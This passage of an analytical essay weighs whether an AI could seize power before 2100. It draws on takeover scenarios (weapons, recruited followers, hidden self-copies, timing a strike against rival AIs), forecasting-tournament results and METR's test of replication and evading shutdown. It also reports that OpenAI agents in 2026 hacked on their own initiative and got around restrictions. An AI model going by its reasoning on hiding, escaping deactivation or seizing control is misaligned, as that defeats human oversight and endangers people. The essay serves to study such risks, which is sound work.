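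Grace's best argument is that human power comes less from individual intelligence than from other people's accumulated discoveries and the banks, phones and markets that let people work together. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the same technology, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

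Grace infers from this that one system somewhat cleverer than a person could not outdo a whole society at inventing weapons. Its easiest way to gain influence would be to sell its work, but then its customers would get the results and its owners would probably get the money. People might also distrust it, or refuse to let it own property or hold office. They would have reason to hire a slightly worse system, or a person with good software, if that was easier to trust.

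Grace allows that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, the abilities that made human societies strong. A million cooperating copies would resemble a society more than a single genius. Grace therefore treats the total amount of thinking that AI systems do for their own ends as an open empirical question. People are safe from a takeover if that total is slightly more than von Neumann's thinking, but probably not if it equals that of a million human civilisations. The objector's case is therefore much stronger against a lone system on a rented server than against one that has already paid for, or stolen, a great deal of computing.

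### Weapons and followers

Cotra, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky have each described how an AI might get past human opposition. In Cotra's scenario, a company runs many copies of an AI scientist, which produce decades' worth of inventions in months. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and pays somebody to mix the resulting proteins to make microscopic machines, which spread through the air and kill everyone at once. In Karnofsky's scenario, copies of an AI and their human helpers build an army somewhere nobody can switch the copies off.

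Critics of these scenarios argue that more thinking may not produce much more science. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years, but discovery has not obviously sped up. They add that building new weapons takes specialised factories, rare skills and many rounds of testing. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to get from first design to large-scale production. A secret biological weapon would have to work the first time it was used, which would mean testing it on living things beforehand without anyone finding out.

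Part of this criticism is that weapons take years to develop, but good planning can shorten that time, and existing programmes lose years to budgets and politics. The point about secrecy is stronger. A hidden system can't place large orders for unusual equipment without attracting attention, and opponents who find a half-built weapon can destroy it. Secrecy matters less in Cotra's scenario, because the company is paying for the research and wants it to succeed. So this criticism counts most against a system that starts on its own with little money.

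The same critics doubt that an AI could win loyal followers. Napoleon and Genghis Khan led people in person, and an AI on a screen might not inspire the same devotion. A human leader serving as its public face could turn against it, and a government could freeze the accounts it used for bribes. Defenders of the scenarios reply that many people have ruled through someone else, and that AI systems are learning social skills from conversations with millions of users.

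The persuasion experiments of 2026 partly support both sides, since the AI was better than professionals at changing minds but the effect mostly faded. An AI can pay contractors for ordinary jobs, but nobody has shown that it can win the loyalty of large numbers of people who know they are helping it against everyone else.

### Would AI systems check one another?

People defending themselves against the AI would have AI systems too. Hoel expects a "tangled bank" of many specialised systems, because getting better at one task often means getting worse at another. If so, no single system would have all the skills needed for a takeover. General-purpose models are some evidence against his view, since the same model can now write software, manage a shop and argue about politics.

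General AI systems might hold each other back. If one of ten equally resourced systems attacks and the other nine unite against it, they have nine times its resources. Under Lanchester's square law, the attacker would have to be 81 times as effective per unit of resources to match them. Banks and governments could also use AI to detect theft and intrusion at machine speed, and would probably have better systems than a newcomer could afford.

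This balance depends on the other systems joining the defence, and they might cooperate with the attacker instead. Kokotajlo expects AIs to be good at coordinating, and points out that the conquistadors spent much of their time fighting each other and still won. Kokotajlo concludes that AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely among themselves. The claim about coordination is mostly an assertion. Copies of one model seem likely to cooperate, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Systems with different goals, from companies that distrust each other, face the same problem of trust that people do. In the simulated vending contest, an agent agreed on a minimum price with its rivals and soon undercut it.

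Competition also affects when an AI would strike. *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* describes groups of AI systems racing to seize resources. A group that waits may become strong enough to defeat people, but a rival may move first. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of winning now and would have a 50% chance in five years. If a rival has a 20% chance of moving first each year, waiting gives the group about a 16% chance overall, so it should wait. If the yearly chance is 30%, waiting gives it only about 8%, so it should attack now.

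Rivalry could therefore provoke an early attempt that fails and alerts everyone to the danger, which would be much better for people than a well-prepared one. But a group with human allies could risk acting sooner, and even a failed attempt might do great damage.

A balance among AI systems also wouldn't necessarily protect people. Spain and Portugal competed with each other for decades, but their rivalry did little to protect the people whose land they took. If companies and countries hand over more and more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals, as in the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could lose most of their influence without any one system winning. A balance would help people only if enough of the systems worked for them.

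### Goals that don't require a victory

The reader who questioned Hoel's word "consistently" also thought an AI would have little reason to play Conquer the World, because staying alive is much easier. Far more goals require an AI to be useful or to go unnoticed than to defeat anybody.

| Goal | What it needs from people | Whom it has to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Earn its running costs by honest work | Customers who find it useful | Nobody, though it has competitors |
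| Run a large company | Owners who put it in charge | Business rivals, by lawful means |
| Keep a small hidden copy running | That nobody looks closely | Nobody, unless someone finds it |
| Steal a large sum | That nobody notices in time | Whoever tries to get the money back |
| Steer a government's decisions | Officials who trust its advice | Competing advisers |
| Kill a great many people | That nobody notices the preparations | Whoever discovers the plan |
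| Rule against everyone's wishes | Nothing that they give willingly | Governments, armies and rival AI systems, again and again |

A plan gets harder to hide as it grows. If each helper who knows the secret has a 1% chance of revealing it, and they act independently, the chance that nobody reveals it is about 90% with 10 such helpers, 37% with 100, and nearly zero with 1,000. Using helpers who don't know what they are working on lowers the risk, but people eventually notice a large theft or an outbreak of disease.

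Being useful has no such limit, because customers and owners want a useful system to grow. A system could spend decades as a valued adviser or manager and come into conflict with people only after it controlled a great deal. Hoel's comparison of one worker against a map full of bases would no longer apply by then. Until then, people would still have the advantage if they checked what the system was doing and kept the ability to replace it.

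## Is there enough time before 2100?

Whether a system could achieve a large goal this century depends on its arrival date (A), the year someone first builds a capable system, and on the delay (D), the number of years the system then needs to get into a position to achieve the goal. The delay would be decades for a system that planned to spend that long making itself useful. The goal is out of reach this century only if A + D is later than 2100.

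| Arrival date | Delay that would put success beyond 2100 | Growth per year that turns $10,000 into $1 trillion in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | More than 70 years | 30% |
| 2035 | More than 65 years | 33% |
| 2050 | More than 50 years | 45% |
| 2065 | More than 35 years | 69% |
| 2080 | More than 20 years | 151% |

The arrival date matters most for plans that take a few decades. In the earlier example, a system took 32 years to build its own industry, so it would finish by 2100 if it arrived by 2068. A system whose money grew by only 7% a year would not reach a trillion dollars by 2100, however early it arrived.

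Nobody knows either number, so we have to add up the possibilities:

$$P(\text{in time})=\sum_a P(A=a)\,P(D\le 2100-a)$$

Suppose a capable system has a 40% chance of arriving in 2040, a 40% chance of arriving in 2070 and a 20% chance of not arriving this century. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the system would need less than 60 years to achieve its goals, and a 50% chance that it would need less than 30, should give a 56% chance that it would have enough time before 2100. Someone who puts those chances at only 25% and 10% should say 14%. If news from AI laboratories persuades both of them to change the arrival chances to 70% for 2040, 20% for 2070 and 10% for not this century, their answers rise to 73% and about 20%. So a person who expects the system to need a long time has little reason to change their mind when arrival dates move closer.

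### What the two groups forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute found much the same pattern among real forecasters in a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival. Hadshar reports that 169 forecasters took part, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with each other's arguments for long enough to understand them.

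Rosenberg and colleagues designed the eight-week debate of April and May 2023 partly to test this suspicion. They chose eleven sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven concerned participants, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Every two weeks, each sceptic had a video call with a concerned participant in which both had to summarise the other's view.

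By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well, but they still disagreed. The median sceptic's forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe here means extinction, or a collapse so deep that humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had reacted to AI more seriously than they had expected, not because of the sceptics' arguments. *Risk Analysis* published the study, Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

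| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody develops powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Somebody develops it by 2100, but it doesn't come into wide use | 20.4% | 4% |
| World output in some year up to 2070 exceeds its previous peak by more than 15% | 2% | 43% |
| AI causes the deaths of over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
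| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups agreed almost exactly on whether powerful AI would arrive this century, but their median dates for AI displacing people were 405 years apart. Most sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100, so their median date for displacement implies a delay of at least 350 years between the two. This inference is rough, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people. Three of the eleven sceptics said that AI would never displace people.

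However, the question behind the sceptics' estimate of 2450 required AI to have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. An AI could achieve a large goal long before that, such as becoming a billionaire or doing terrible damage. The date also depends on what people decide to allow. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the sceptics expected people to stay in charge for centuries, but much weaker evidence that they thought a determined AI would need centuries to achieve a large goal.

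The groups' views about the long run were also surprisingly close. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in human well-being below 4 on a 0-to-10 scale.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
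| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would eventually do something terrible, compared with the concerned group's 40%, but they spread that chance over a thousand years. They gave a 7.6% chance for this century, which is still more than sixty times their forecast of an existential catastrophe. Several said their own forecasts were worryingly high.

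### Why the sceptics expected a long delay

The sceptics gave four main reasons for thinking that powerful AI would not soon be followed by AI dominance.

The skeptical participants expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people, even after AI beat people in 95% of economically important fields. Self-driving cars, they argued, had shown how long the last few difficulties can take to solve. The concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development once it could do research as well as people, so it would soon be able to do the remaining tasks too.

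Many tasks that are easy for people, such as picking up a cup, are hard for machines, even those that are very good at mathematics. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Ash, who knew how difficult it is to keep machines running, doubted most disaster scenarios that lacked an enormous advance in robotics. Quentin, from the concerned group, answered that an AI could pay, bribe or blackmail people to act for it, and could do many other things through computers alone. Andon Labs' AI shop manager has since paid people to do ordinary work, though not to carry out a plan that most people would want to stop.

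Some sceptics thought AI might run out of useful training data. Two said in later interviews that they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sight, sound and touch as people do. Gus thought AI would need new ideas before it could act independently. Ume, a concerned participant, thought a clever combination of existing methods would be enough if computing power kept growing. The agents of 2026 partly support Ume's view, because they act for hours without supervision and are still built around language models.

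The sceptics' last reason was that deployment takes time. Ash argued in 2023 that any really new technology in wide use by 2030 would already have to be on sale. Two concerned participants, Quentin and Zoe, chose the time needed to bring AI into the economy as one of the sceptics' best points.

How fast AI would improve itself is crucial to the concerned group's reply about the long tail. Kim, a sceptic, pointed out that many technologies help to improve themselves without any explosion. Trucks carry truck parts, and engineers use computers to design better chips. What matters is how strong the feedback is. If each unit of progress directly causes r further units, and each of those causes r more, the total is

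$$1+r+r^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-r}\qquad\text{for } r<1$$

Feedback doubles the original progress if r = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, progress continues until something else stops it.

Kim thought r was probably below 1 because AI companies could have hired far more of the world's millions of clever people but chose not to, presumably because the extra progress wasn't worth the salaries. Xander replied that talented researchers are hard to find and take years to train, whereas a company could copy an AI researcher immediately and run it for a fraction of a salary. Kim had already accepted that cheaper AI researchers would make a difference. Dean, another sceptic, added that the copies would need data centres, which take a long time to build.

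Xander's reply seems right about the cost of labour. Companies' reluctance to hire at 2023 salaries is weak evidence of what they would do if the same work cost a hundredth as much. The limit Dean raises on the speed of the feedback still applies, but data centres take only years to build.

The sceptics' other reasons also explain only part of the delay. A long tail of tasks, poor robots, scarce data and slow customers could together account for several decades, which might be enough to push a takeover past 2100 if a capable system arrived in 2070. They don't account for 350 years. The rest of the delay probably comes from the futures the sceptics thought likely. They expected that AI might remain a tool, that people or other AI systems might keep it under control, or that people and machines might gradually merge. Some also imagined that civilisation might collapse and recover. These are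 all reasons to think an AI wouldn't take over, but most have little bearing on how fast one could do so if it tried.

### A crux that evaluators could settle by 2030

Rosenberg and colleagues also wanted to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts (cruxes). They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. Everyone then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on a few more.

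The best question for bringing the two groups closer concerned METR, which was then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR, or a project with similar aims, would conclude by 31 December 2030 that the most advanced AI models can do all of the following:

1. "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", which means making detailed, workable plans to copy themselves without direct human help;
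2. "effectively acquire resources", which means getting hold of whatever they need to run and to make copies, without relying on people to provide it;
3. "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'", which means resisting attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

The evaluators must show that AI has these abilities, either in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it, and they decide what counts as effective. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance of a yes, and the median concerned participant gave 25%.

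In the study's main results, a yes would have raised the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, though in an appendix on the same question the median after a yes is only 0.25%. Gus's forecast would have risen from 0.5% to 5%, because such abilities would suggest that developers were building systems that are hard to control. Kim's would have risen from 0.02% to 5%. Kim especially feared an AI that spread like a computer virus and that nobody could hunt down.

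Other participants would have reacted differently. James, a sceptic, thought the abilities might turn out to be very weak, and that finding them would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. Ume would have dropped from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system would be unlikely to reveal its abilities to its evaluators, so one that did would probably be on our side.

Even this question would have done little to settle the disagreement. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2% and Yael, a concerned participant, at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. After a yes they would have been 30.3 points apart, because Yael would have become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. After a no they would have been 19.2 points apart. The expected gap is

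$$q\,g_{yes}+(1-q)\,g_{no}$$

where q is the chance of a yes and the two values of g are the gaps after each answer. Blake's and Yael's own estimates of q were 15% and 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, only one point less than before.

It is very hard for any question to do better with people whose forecasts are so low. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise that forecast to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics therefore had to consider very alarming evidence unlikely or start with a higher forecast.

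### Has anything met the test?

No published evaluation appears to meet all three conditions as of early October 2026. Current models can probably write a workable plan for copying themselves. They have improved greatly at the separate tasks of replication, but only in simplified tests. Avoiding deactivation is the condition furthest from being met, because the developer has kept control of the computers in every public case.

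That condition is also vague. A system might meet it by paying several cloud companies to run its copies, so that the surviving copies could replace any that someone switched off. Or it might have to hide inside someone else's secure computers, which would be much harder. Zoe thought both would be difficult, because cloud companies keep records that investigators could use to trace the copies.

More than four years remain before the deadline, and success rates on the separate tasks have been rising fast. The sceptics' forecast of 1% now looks too low, although a "yes" answer is still far from certain.

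The events of 2026 come closer to settling another of the study's questions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems, costing at least $10 million, after it showed power-seeking behaviour. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance of happening by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 30%. The study's list of power-seeking behaviour includes an AI hacking on its own initiative and getting around its developers' attempts to restrict it.

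OpenAI's agents did both in 2026, and OpenAI then stopped a training run and paused tool use for its most capable models. Whether a pause counts as disabling a system is debatable. Even if it clearly did, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would still have been only 0.2%, so these events wouldn't have changed many sceptics' minds.

### When do forecasters now expect a capable system?

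Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have to be read together with their definitions, because they predict different events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its expert panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general" AI and on the first general AI system. The general system must be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, among other things, while the weaker standard involves no robotics. The AI Futures Project predicts when AI will begin to improve itself.

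| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | General AI, by the Institute's definition | 80% chance before 2100; if so, a median of 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
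| AI Futures Project | AI begins to improve itself | Within two to ten years |

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that general AI arrives this century, and their median chance of that is 80%. Someone who held both views would give only a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050 (half of 80%).

The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect faster progress partly because of METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that these horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, about seven more doublings would bring it to 2,000 hours, or one working year, in the second half of 2028. But this extends a trend in software tasks far beyond what METR can currently measure, and it assumes that success half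 the time is good enough.

None of these definitions quite matches the system the objection is about. An AI might fall short of the best professionals in a few occupations and still be very good at making money or persuading people. Another might meet the Institute's standard but never pursue a goal of its own. Still, an arrival between 2032 and 2050 would leave 50 to 68 years of the century, so the sceptics would need a delay longer than that to rule out success on grounds of time alone.

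### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, a follow-up in September 2025 found that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that later occurred.

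The participants in the 2023 debate may have made a similar mistake about how well AI would forecast. The median sceptic gave a 19% chance, and the median concerned participant a 33% chance, that an AI in 2030 would be more accurate on 100 questions than the median forecast of a team of ten superforecasters. According to ForecastBench, whose results are disputed, AI had roughly matched individual superforecasters by July 2026, though a team is harder to beat.

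The Forecasting Research Institute has also warned, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to take arrival dates before 2050 seriously. The warning also matters for the sceptics, because the evidence that would have changed their minds most was other superforecasters becoming more worried. If superforecasters have been slow to see AI progress coming, they may also be slow to become worried about it.

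People have also expected AI progress too soon. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. Passing a test on schedule is also much easier than changing the world on schedule. Timothy B. Lee's mistake about delivery robots supports the sceptics, because he misjudged how long the robots would take rather than whether they would arrive.

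Nobody has shown that they can forecast either AI's arrival or the delay over the period that matters here. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most of the evidence on human forecasting concerns political events up to two years ahead. In one study that looked 25 years ahead, experts still beat simple extrapolation on some types of question, but they were much less accurate than over two years. Forecasters can check their estimates of AI's arrival against new results every few months, but they can't check their estimates of the delay in the same way until somebody has built a capable system.
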